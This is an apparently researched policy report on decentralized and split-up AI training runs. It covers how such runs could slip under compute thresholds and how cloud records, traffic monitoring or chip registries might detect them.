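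The competition that began in June produced Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion weights. TAO Daily also reported plans for a 24-billion-weight model. Teutonic-I outscored the larger Covenant-72B by 75.3 to 67.1 on MMLU and by 62.3 to 57.6 on average over 11 tests. The miners chose their own training data, and dendriteholdings, the account that published the model, doesn't name the datasets in its evaluation pool or describe any check for leaked test questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the data. In any case, a small model can outscore a larger one even if the network hasn't grown.

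Developers have also demonstrated this kind of training with larger models. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that the developer Jon Durbin trained a model with 176 billion weights across four nodes connected by the internet. As with Orion-100B, the model's size is a poor measure of how much computation the run used, because a developer can train a huge model for only an hour.

A single donor supplied the computing for a larger open training run than any of these networks has carried out. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public run on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token and was due to finish pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on December 1. This pretraining would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's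 total.

### Who could stop an open run?

Public runs are easy to find because anyone can follow their progress on a live dashboard or a blockchain, but their contributors are harder to find. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants in Covenant-72B from blockchain identifiers. Because those identifiers can change owners, even the people who ran the project know only the minimum number of participants.

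Kryś and colleagues worry that a government that finds such a run may be unable to stop it. Publishing a model's weights already makes it harder to withdraw, but running a large model for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in big clusters, and a government can act against those. In a true peer-to-peer network, participants would verify each other's work with cryptographic proofs and exchange updates directly. If some machines disappeared, the rest would reorganize and continue. Neither training nor running the model would depend on a central server that a government could switch off or a company that it could order to stop.

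No network had reached this point by mid-2025, and none seems to have since. Nous Research says programs on a blockchain coordinate Psyche's runs "with no human intermediary". Yet the Consilience run accepted only approved participants, and Nous decided to end it and chose what to train next. In the Agora run, Pluralis's own machines held the first and last parts of the model, so training could not continue without them.

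Covenant-72B was more open but still depended on a few central parts. The validator chose which updates to use, and participants exchanged updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, a large US internet company. They also downloaded their training data from hosted storage. An order to Cloudflare or the validator's operator could have interrupted the run, at least until the organizers moved to another provider.

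Events on Bittensor suggest that a project on an open network may be able to continue after its developer leaves. Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, left Bittensor on April 10, 2026, and sold about $10 million of the network's currency. Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network centrally and called its decentralization "theatre". According to BlockEden.xyz, miners then restarted all three of Covenant AI's subnets from the open-source code, without a central operator.

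The subnet survived the loss of the company that built it because the code was public and another well-known person, Steeves, took over within days. TAO Daily describes Teutonic as his complete rebuild of the subnet's training system, with its first model online by April 13, and he is the first author of the report on Teutonic-I. BlockEden.xyz suggests that the restart arguably proves the network is decentralized after all, but this is only half right, because the restart relied on a well-known person as well as public code. A government that shut down one operator should expect someone else to be able to resume from the published code and weights. It could probably identify the new operator too, as long as the network needs somebody to set the rules and distribute the rewards.

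Responsibility is already becoming harder to assign. Covenant AI designed Covenant-72B, selected its data and released it, so a regulator could reasonably treat the company as the developer. Teutonic-I came from a long series of winning submissions by miners who each used whatever data and hardware they liked. Steeves's team organized the contest, but it didn't set how long anyone should train and hasn't published a total for the compute. In a larger contest of this kind, even an organizer who wanted to comply might not know whether the model had crossed the EU's threshold.

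These gaps matter less while open networks remain so far behind. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralized AI lags well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in the meantime. But Epoch AI points out that open networks limit how small a model governments can regulate through large data centers, since people can train some models without those facilities.

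A rule on smaller groups of chips would cover some of today's networks. Each contributor to Covenant-72B used eight B200s, which have roughly the computing speed of 18 H100s, so all of them would have had to register under MIRI's proposed limit of the equivalent of 16 H100s. People who join the smaller runs with a single graphics card would not have to register.

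## Could a large run be split among sites too small to report?

In May 2026, Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, published the main study of how far sub-threshold training could go.

### The scenario

In Rahman's scenario, a developer wants to train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B. Each site stays within MIRI's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents and has a 100 Mbit/s connection. The government monitors internet traffic, electricity and water use, satellite images and heat, and inspects suspicious buildings.

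The developer has up to 740 days. That limit comes from a model of how long a training run is worth continuing. If chips, training methods and budgets keep improving, a run that takes too long loses to one that starts later with better equipment. The longest worthwhile run, in years, is:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the growth rates of computing speed per dollar, training efficiency, and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that MIRI's agreement would slow annual growth to 6 percent for computing speed per dollar, 50 percent for training efficiency, and 3 percent for spending. Expressed as continuous rates, these add up to 0.49, so T is about two years.

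The two-year allowance therefore only makes sense if a treaty is holding back other developers. If a developer were only avoiding today's European or Californian rules, its model would be out of date long before the two years were up.

### From operations to quality

Rahman's simulator starts with the operations that the chips perform and multiplies them by a series of factors between 0 and 1:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

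quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

The factor η covers the losses from splitting the run among sites. It is the product of separate factors for infrequent synchronization, compression and averaging many replicas, with a fourth if the sites also have to divide the model between them. The last factor, χ, covers overtraining, which happens because a small site can only hold a small model.

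Rahman's case for 10^25 FLOP uses 34 sites, each with a full copy of a model with 160 billion weights:

1. Over 740 days, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations.
2. The replicas take 19 inner steps between synchronizations. Rahman's formula for this loss is 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of inner steps and α is about 0.05 for a model of roughly this size. The factor is about 0.94.
3. Compressing the updates 150-fold costs another 1 percent, a factor of 0.99.
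4. Averaging 34 replicas is much the largest loss, with a factor of about 0.40.
5. Together these give an η of 0.37, which leaves 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute.
6. The model trains on seven times the efficient amount of data, so χ is 0.625 and the quality-adjusted compute is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

One data center could have trained an equally good model with less than a quarter of the operations. The replica factor looks reasonable, since Google's scaling law for DiLoCo, extended to 34 replicas, gives about 0.43.

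### What each threshold would cost

The next table gives Rahman's cheapest arrangement for each target. The operations performed are the local-equivalent compute divided by η.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Operations performed | Local-equivalent compute | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's proposed ban) | 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
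| 10^25 (EU) | 34 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 (California) | 4,706 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The costs cover only hardware, not electricity, premises or staff. The $31 million case assumes that the agreement limits only computing speed. Rahman estimates that the memory limit MIRI has since added would raise the cost of that case by roughly half.

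MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls costs like these "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for someone with a strong enough motive. That is fair for the first two rows, because a company or a rich individual could pay $1.6 million or $31 million. Few organizations could spend $3.8 billion on a secret project.

The bottom row overstates the cost of breaking California's law, though, because Rahman compares the threshold with local-equivalent compute, while the law counts the operations a developer actually uses. On that count, the 625-site run is already two and a half times over the threshold, at about an eighth of the cost. It would also produce a much worse model than the threshold suggests, one that a single data center could match with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

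The row also combines rules from different places. Neither California nor the EU requires anyone to register small groups of chips, so a developer avoiding only those laws has no reason to use sites this small. The first row is the one that tests MIRI's proposal, because the treaty contains both the 10^24 ban and the 16-chip limit.

### How the largest case compares with real training runs

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Rahman's 4,706 sites would reach a fifth of that in local-equivalent compute. After the adjustment for quality, they would reach about one twenty-fourth, which is the same as Epoch's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, a 2023 model. The hidden model could still be much better than GPT-4, because its developer could use newer methods and data.

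However, Grok 4 may be a misleading comparison. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, covers a December 4 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. These include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and warns that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

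backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. The post notes that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning. It points to Plan A, a proposed framework that would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner.

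How much sooner depends on which capabilities matter. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that this year's methods are three times as efficient. If so, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, about five times the quality-adjusted compute of Rahman's largest case.

A hidden developer would also need to know the efficient training methods. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If that is true, an outsider with the same chips would get a worse model, but under Plan A the outsider could read about those methods.

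### How far the simulator stretches the evidence

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas. The larger cases extrapolate from those results to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many replicas. Covenant-72B is still the largest real run of this kind.

That makes the first row the most believable. It needs about three times as many operations as Covenant-72B but only two replicas, and in published experiments using two replicas reduced quality very little. One site could almost do the run alone. Rahman assumes the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a single site at 40 percent of its rated speed would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 740 days. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore be only slightly above what the 16-chip limit already allows.

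The second row is plausible but untested. Covenant-72B averaged about 17 contributions per round, so Rahman's case has twice as many replicas of a model about twice as large. But Rahman's case would require over 50 times as many operations.

The fourth row is much less reliable. Its sites work in pairs to hold a model of 180 billion weights, so there are about 2,350 replicas. Yet the published η is 0.39, slightly better than the 0.37 for 34 replicas and far better than the 0.15 for the 625-site case. These values are hard to reconcile with a penalty that grows with the number of replicas.

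The chips in this case would also be idle most of the time. About 75,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed could perform 3.8 × 10^27 operations in 740 days, but the table implies only a fifteenth of that. Slow connections are the likely reason, because the two sites in each pair have to exchange data during every update. In a similar case that Rahman ran at 10 Mbit/s, the shortfall is about a hundredfold. The $3.8 billion cost therefore results largely from assuming 100 Mbit/s. It could be much lower with better links or a better way to split the model, though a realistic replica penalty could raise it.

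MIRI's descriptions have also varied. In April, before the paper came out, it wrote that such a network would need tens of thousands of nodes.

Rahman names two further sources of error. One is the loss from compressing the data that sites exchange when they split a model. With eight sites per copy of the model and cautious assumptions, this loss alone would cut the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site network by 49 percent. The other is the scaling law behind χ, which researchers fitted to models trained with at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It could be wrong in either direction at larger scales.

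### Is the study too generous or too cautious?

Rahman concedes three assumptions that favor the developer: every site finishes its work on time, the developer has as much good data as the run can use, and the developer is willing to train for two years while the authorities search.

Data is probably the most serious of these. Rahman says the largest cases need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The table implies even more, since by the 6ND formula, training a model of 180 billion weights with 2.5 × 10^26 operations takes about 235 trillion tokens, 15 times what Llama 3.1-405B used. The developer would have to repeat data many times or generate it, and a model learns less from data each time it is repeated. The 34-site run needs about 28 trillion tokens, less than twice Llama's total, and the two-site run needs only 3 trillion.

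The published numbers don't support Rahman's reply on training time, which is that the arrangements would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months. The cheapest arrangements only just reach their targets in 740 days, so in six months they would do about a quarter of the work. To reach the targets in six months, the developer would need more than four times as many sites, because adding replicas lowers efficiency. For the EU threshold, this would still cost some hundreds of millions of dollars at most, so the general point holds.

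Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can continue training without late or broken machines, but someone still has to repair the broken ones. While training Llama 3.1-405B, Meta had one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 75,000 chips would produce a failure every 40 minutes, or about 27,000 over the whole run, spread across 4,706 sites. The 34-site network would have one failure every four days.

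Rahman replies more broadly that the simulator usually assumes worse performance beyond the scale researchers have tested. Its first version assumed that updates were compressed only 16-fold. Covenant-72B then compressed them 146-fold with little apparent harm and spent 94.5 percent of its time computing, so Rahman raised the default to 150. Covenant's result is good evidence that the original setting was too cautious, but weaker evidence about training over a 100 Mbit/s connection, because its participants may have had faster links.

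The overtraining factor also overstates the loss in moderate cases, because developers often overtrain on purpose. This applies to a run that uses seven times the efficient amount of data, but much less to the largest case, which uses 51 times that amount.

Epoch AI warned that volunteer networks may not gather enough chips, but this concern applies less to a developer who can buy them. The 75,000 H100s in the largest case are only about 0.5 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch counted worldwide in late 2025.

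### How much power would the sites draw?

Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100s at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. A site at MIRI's limit has two of them, or about 20 kilowatts of IT power. Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.4 for cooling and other overheads brings the site to about 29 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of two dozen American homes. Using the same servers for every case gives these totals at full load:

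| Case | Sites | Power per site | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 29 kW | 57 kW |
| 10^25 | 34 | 29 kW | 1 MW |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 29 kW | 134 MW |

A 134 MW data center at a single site would be large enough that Epoch AI would try to include it in its database, but the same load spread over 4,706 sites would be hard to notice. Each site's electricity meter would still record its load, but plenty of ordinary businesses use as much, so the reading wouldn't show that anyone was training a model. Satellite images wouldn't show any large cooling systems either.

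The 34-site network would use less power in total than many single commercial buildings. Even a perfect record of large electricity users would not include it, and adding up the sites' power use helps only if somebody already knows which sites are in the same network.

The cost of electricity wouldn't deter the developer either. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering one site for 740 days costs about $50,000, compared with roughly $800,000 for its hardware. Powering the largest network would cost around $240 million at full load, and less if its chips were idle most of the time.

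In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart had already argued that governments should track chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. They warned that distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together, and that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small facilities. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 9 MW. Rahman's sites are about 300 times smaller, so a rule written for 5,000-chip facilities would not cover them.

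### Starting from an open-weight model

All of these cases assume that the developer pretrains a model from scratch. Many companies publish the weights of their models, and a developer who downloads one gets the results of its pretraining for free. By Rahman's figures, a secret $3.8 billion network would provide quality-adjusted compute equal to just over half of the compute used to train the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B. Newer methods and data might still make the secret model better than Llama, but they also improve newer open-weight models.

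Some open-weight models already have dangerous skills. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test the open-weight model GLM 5.3, working alone, built functioning attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using software fixes that had not yet reached users. Someone who wants only that capability can use the existing model instead of training one.

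A developer who wants more can train the downloaded model further. Data that AI companies have recently published on pretraining loss, a model's loss before any later training, show how much this could add. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ greatly in ability.

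*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical pretraining losses. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index, and the tests used different settings, so small differences mean little.

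These gains came from leading companies with excellent data and engineers, and the figures don't show how much compute each gain took. A small secret team might do far worse. INTELLECT-2, for example, may have been weaker than the model it started from. Most open-weight models have already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the easiest improvements may have been made.

Memory also limits the size of the model a small site can train. In Rahman's cases, 16 H100s can train a model of about 91 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. A developer at one small site would have to choose a smaller model or adjust only a fraction of the weights.

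MIRI's agreement covers this route by limiting further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. But a developer could exceed that limit using a single unregistered site. At 40 percent of its rated speed, the site could reach 10^23 FLOP in three to six months, depending on the number format. Reinforcement learning would take longer, because chips work less efficiently while a model is generating text. For a model of 32 billion weights, 10^23 FLOP is enough to generate and learn from about 39 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

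## Can a split-up run be recognized from network traffic or cloud records?

Whether a split-up run can be recognized depends mostly on who owns the chips. If the developer rents them, the cloud provider has records of what it supplied, to whom and for how long. If the developer owns them, an outsider may have little to study except the traffic on each site's internet connection.

### Splitting a job like a bank deposit

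In compute structuring, a developer splits or alters a computing job so that no part of it triggers a rule. It resembles what financial investigators call structuring, where people make several smaller cash deposits to avoid the report US banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines how cloud providers could catch it.

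A developer can split a training run over time. To train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it could rent chips for four jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, using different accounts or providers, and start each job from the weights the previous one produced. Each job would stay below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although the model's total compute would exceed it. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest approach because the training hardly changes. The model loses no quality, but each job still needs a large cluster to finish in a reasonable time.

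The developer can also run the parts at the same time, with each provider hosting replicas of the model that periodically exchange updates. Low-communication methods make this far more practical.

Seferis and Fist also consider masking, which means disguising a training run as another job, such as a weather simulation. These tactics only make the total compute harder to see, so laws that count cumulative compute still apply.

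### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's code or data. It knows the number and type of chips because it bills for them by the hour. The bill alone sets an upper limit on the computing a customer could have done. For example, 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Providers also track power use, traffic between machines, and data entering and leaving the cluster. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are.

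In a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, list signs that could separate large training runs from inference, which is running a finished model for its users:

| What the provider observes | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fast links between chips | Across a large cluster | Within small groups |
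| Traffic leaving the cluster | Little, to few addresses | Constant, to many addresses |
| Chip activity | Chips work in step, with regular bursts of data | Follows demand, with dips at night |

Amazon and other cloud companies already look for customers mining cryptocurrency, which Heim and Egan offer as evidence that this kind of detection can work. They also calculated that 10^26 operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s, which would cost about $350 million to rent, so a provider would surely notice the customer.

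These signs are suited to recognizing pretraining in one cluster. If a low-communication run were split across providers, each would see a smaller training job that occasionally sends data elsewhere. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving users, because generating attempts at problems involves much the same computation as answering users' questions.

### How the proposed detection method works

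Seferis and Fist avoid much of this difficulty by not trying to classify jobs precisely. They want to flag anything that could be training and let inspectors sort it out. Their method has two stages, which amount to these steps:

1. The provider records the operations each job's chips could perform, their combined speed, and the bandwidth between machines.
2. It compares these figures with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two as potentially training. A job that the customer declares to be training counts as training anyway.
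3. For each customer, the provider or a regulator adds up flagged jobs that ran one after another. If the total operations or the average speed is too high, the customer goes to inspection.
4. They do the same for flagged jobs that ran simultaneously and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then for combinations of simultaneous and successive jobs.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, one proposal is to screen individual jobs at 10^24, so that the first stage of screening can catch a piece as small as a hundredth of a run that just reaches the threshold.

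The speed limit is meant to make structuring too slow to be worthwhile. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they consider the method successful if it forces the developer to take three years or more. By then, other models would have overtaken the hidden one. They don't give a number for the limit, but performing 10^26 operations in three years would take about 1,070 H100s running at their full rated speed. A customer that stays below that speed can't reach the threshold sooner, however many successive jobs it runs.

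They argue that a developer can try to mask a job by adding fake activity but can't remove the computing that training needs. The chips would still exceed the thresholds, whatever else they appeared to be doing.

The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, and that these providers record the necessary measurements, know who their customers are, and share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers currently share such information only partially.

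### What the study leaves untested

Seferis and Fist argue that the method should catch each tactic, but they don't test it on real or simulated cloud records, and they report no rates of missed runs or false alarms. They note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so a realistic test would need records held by cloud providers.

False alarms could be common. Exceeding the limit on either total operations or speed is enough to trigger an inspection, so a customer who rented 1,100 H100s for one afternoon would trigger one. Seferis and Fist think this is acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the speed limit falls with the threshold. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, the limit would be about 107 H100s, which cost around $535 an hour at the rental price Heim and Egan assumed. Many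 startups and universities could afford that. At the 10^24 threshold in MIRI's proposed ban, the limit would be 11 H100s, and inspectors would have to check almost everyone who rents two AI servers.

The amount of data that should count as suspicious is just as uncertain. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of an ordinary run (the size of the model times the number of updates). They argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave plenty of traffic to detect.

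Covenant-72B provides a rough test of whether a traffic limit could detect a split-up run. Ordinary data parallelism with 16-bit numbers would have required each participant to upload about 24 petabytes. Under the published settings, each uploaded about 11 terabytes, roughly 2,200 times less. A provider could easily measure that much traffic, but if it set its limit a thousand times below ordinary traffic, at 24 terabytes, the uploads would have stayed under it. Downloads would have exceeded the limit, because a participant that collected every other participant's updates received about 200 terabytes. The provider could have caught this run only by counting traffic in both directions or setting a lower limit, and a lower limit would flag more customers who were just moving large datasets.

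Seferis and Fist also say that a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so any that does deserves suspicion. This rule worked better when companies trained each model in one place. Microsoft now links data centers in different states for joint training, and reinforcement learning can use attempts at tasks that a model generated on chips elsewhere. A provider would need to know about these legitimate arrangements to avoid flagging them.

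They concede only one case where detection would fail, which is training that needs almost no communication. In some experiments, researchers trained parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combined them at the end. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model. If it did, traffic between the jobs would reveal little, and the case for checking the hardware would be stronger.

### Why providers would have to combine their records

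If a developer splits a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations equally among five providers, each handles 3 × 10^25, well under California's threshold, and has no way of knowing about the other four. Kryś and colleagues think a provider might notice how much data a cluster sends and which internet addresses it communicates with, but they expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information.

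Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. To protect other customers, providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Heim and Egan also suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. But in the five-provider example, each provider sees only 30 percent, so sharing would have to begin at a much lower level, such as the hundredth that Seferis and Fist suggest for screening jobs.

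Comparing lists works only if the same customer appears under the same identity on each. The method that Seferis and Fist describe adds up jobs by customer, so a developer could evade it by renting through several companies that seem unrelated. Heim and Egan therefore want providers to record a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Banks collect similar information under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to verify its customers' identities.

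For smaller users, Heim and Egan recommend that providers report every six months how much computing they supply to each region. A sudden rise in mid-sized jobs from one country might suggest structuring. Regional totals would be a useful early warning, but they can't identify a run or its developer.

### Which customer checks are in force?

The United States has proposed a general identity rule for cloud customers but doesn't appear to have adopted it. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and require their foreign resellers to do the same. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also includes a section on reporting large AI training runs.

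SIIA, a software industry association, objected that malicious customers could evade the identity checks, while smaller companies would bear extra costs and privacy risks. The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the proposal as in the comment-processing stage.

The government has moved faster on export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows exports of certain chips to China only if the recipient has "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access.

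A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license when overseas data centers use advanced US chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers have to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, and those already providing such services have 90 days to get a license. Before the rule, a company that couldn't legally import one of these chips could often rent one in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export.

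Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about a year to reach the EU's 10^25.

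To account for customers who use several sites, the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That should cover one operator with several connected buildings, but it is less clear whether it covers unrelated providers whose only connection is a customer exchanging compressed updates between them.

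The rule also applies only to customers from particular countries, so it wouldn't expose an American or European developer that split up a run to avoid a domestic law. The EU's and California's compute thresholds don't fill this gap, because the duties they trigger fall on the model's developer and don't in themselves require cloud providers to identify customers or combine records.

International coverage matters because customers can move to providers abroad. Heim and Egan warned that strict US rules could send developers to providers in less regulated countries, and recommended working first with places with many data centers, including the EU, the UK, Japan and Singapore. Seferis and Fist see politics as the main obstacle to sharing records, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to cooperate.

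### Watching the traffic of privately owned sites

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report it. An internet provider can still see how much data a site sends, when it sends it, and where it goes, but encryption hides the contents of nearly all modern traffic.

Low-communication training leaves little that stands out in network traffic. INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronized only once every 38 minutes during training, according to Kryś and colleagues. A Covenant-72B participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, an average of 12.5 Mbit/s, similar to a high-quality live video stream. From outside, an encrypted model update looks much like a backup or any other large file.

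Rahman calculates that sites within MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could together train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP while using less than 40 Mbit/s each. The average US household connection can upload at 57 Mbit/s and download at 310 Mbit/s.

This comparison makes the traffic seem a little more ordinary than it is, because households rarely use their full speed for long. A site transferring data at 40 Mbit/s around the clock would move about 13 terabytes a month, far more than most homes do. But a site with 16 H100s uses as much electricity as a small business, and 13 terabytes would be less surprising on a business connection.

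Even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms, because innocent connections would greatly outnumber those used by the run. If it monitored 10 million business connections, recognized all 34 sites in Rahman's scenario for the EU threshold, and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only 0.3 percent of the flagged connections would belong to the run. A cloud provider has far fewer large customers to check and much more information about each.

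Investigators might narrow the search by looking at where traffic goes, since the sites have to exchange updates with each other or through a shared service. Covenant-72B's participants, for example, used storage from Cloudflare, whose records could have shown many accounts regularly fetching the same files. For a private network, investigators would probably need to combine records from many internet providers. Rahman and Kryś et al. both think a developer could disguise its traffic, and Rahman expects this wouldn't slow the training.

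Rahman rates traffic monitoring as having "very low" effectiveness against both private groups and governments, and doesn't recommend it. The rating is an untested judgment, and Rahman says more research is needed to establish whether any detection method could work. But it is convincing for searches of the whole internet, because a split-up run sends little data and a huge number of other connections look similar. Traffic records could be more useful once investigators have found one site and want to know which others it communicates with.

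### Would slower connections help?

A government could instead try to limit bandwidth. Rahman's simulations show how the cheapest hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP changes with the speed of each site's connection:

| Bandwidth per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million |

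A bandwidth cap of 30 Mbit/s would roughly quadruple the cost compared with 100 Mbit/s, which might not deter a rich developer. A cap of 10 Mbit/s would multiply it by about 90. Rahman therefore rates caps as highly effective against private groups, if a government could enforce them, but not against other governments.

A cap on connection speeds would be hard to enforce, because a faster connection costs almost nothing compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars of chips at each site, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. To be sure of slowing every hidden site to 10 Mbit/s, a government would have to cap everyone at that speed, which is less than a fifth of the average US upload speed. Rahman calls the burden "extreme". A cap on known AI data centers would affect far fewer people, but it wouldn't slow sites the government hadn't found.

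### Detection in the cloud and on the open internet

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting structuring is probably feasible, while Rahman expects hidden developers to have the advantage over traffic monitoring. These conclusions are compatible because Seferis and Fist assume a cooperative company that measures its own machines and checks its customers, whereas Rahman assumes a government observing private machines from outside.

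Detection in the cloud is most plausible when a few large providers each host a substantial part of a frontier run. They would know the customer and see thousands of chips working together, and they could easily add up the total if they shared records. A customer of that size would be hard to miss, but the number of false alarms is unknown because experiments are lacking.

A split-up run is harder to recognize from cloud records when the pieces are small. Low-communication training lets providers host part of a frontier run even if they could never host a whole one, so the assumption of fewer than ten relevant providers may no longer hold. Macrocosmos rented the 48 chips for its Orion-100B test in five data centers. A rented site with 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to reach the 10^24 operations at which Seferis and Fist would screen a job. Screening for fast links between machines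 might catch the site sooner, but it would also flag everyone else who rented a similar pair of servers. To recognize the run, investigators would need records from small providers as well as large ones, and reliable evidence that the customers were connected.

Stricter cloud rules would also give a determined developer a reason to buy chips instead of renting them, which some developers could afford to do at the EU threshold. The developer would then no longer appear in the cloud providers' records, and a government would need another way to trace the hardware, such as a chip registry.

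## What monitoring of chips, money and people would be needed instead?

A chip registry records who holds each AI chip and where, and owners have to update it at every transfer. Investigators who rely on satellite images and power records have to find a building and then work out what is inside. A registry tracks the chips themselves, so sixteen chips in a rented office should be as easy to trace as a hundred thousand in a data center, provided that they were registered.

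### Accounting for every chip

Rahman recommends requiring owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire an AI chip. This accounting suits decentralized training runs because they waste computing power and so need more hardware.

No government appears to keep such a registry today. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says US officials look for smuggled chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions and checks on foreign customers. Officials have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can expose a diverted delivery, but it doesn't create a lasting record of who owns the chips.

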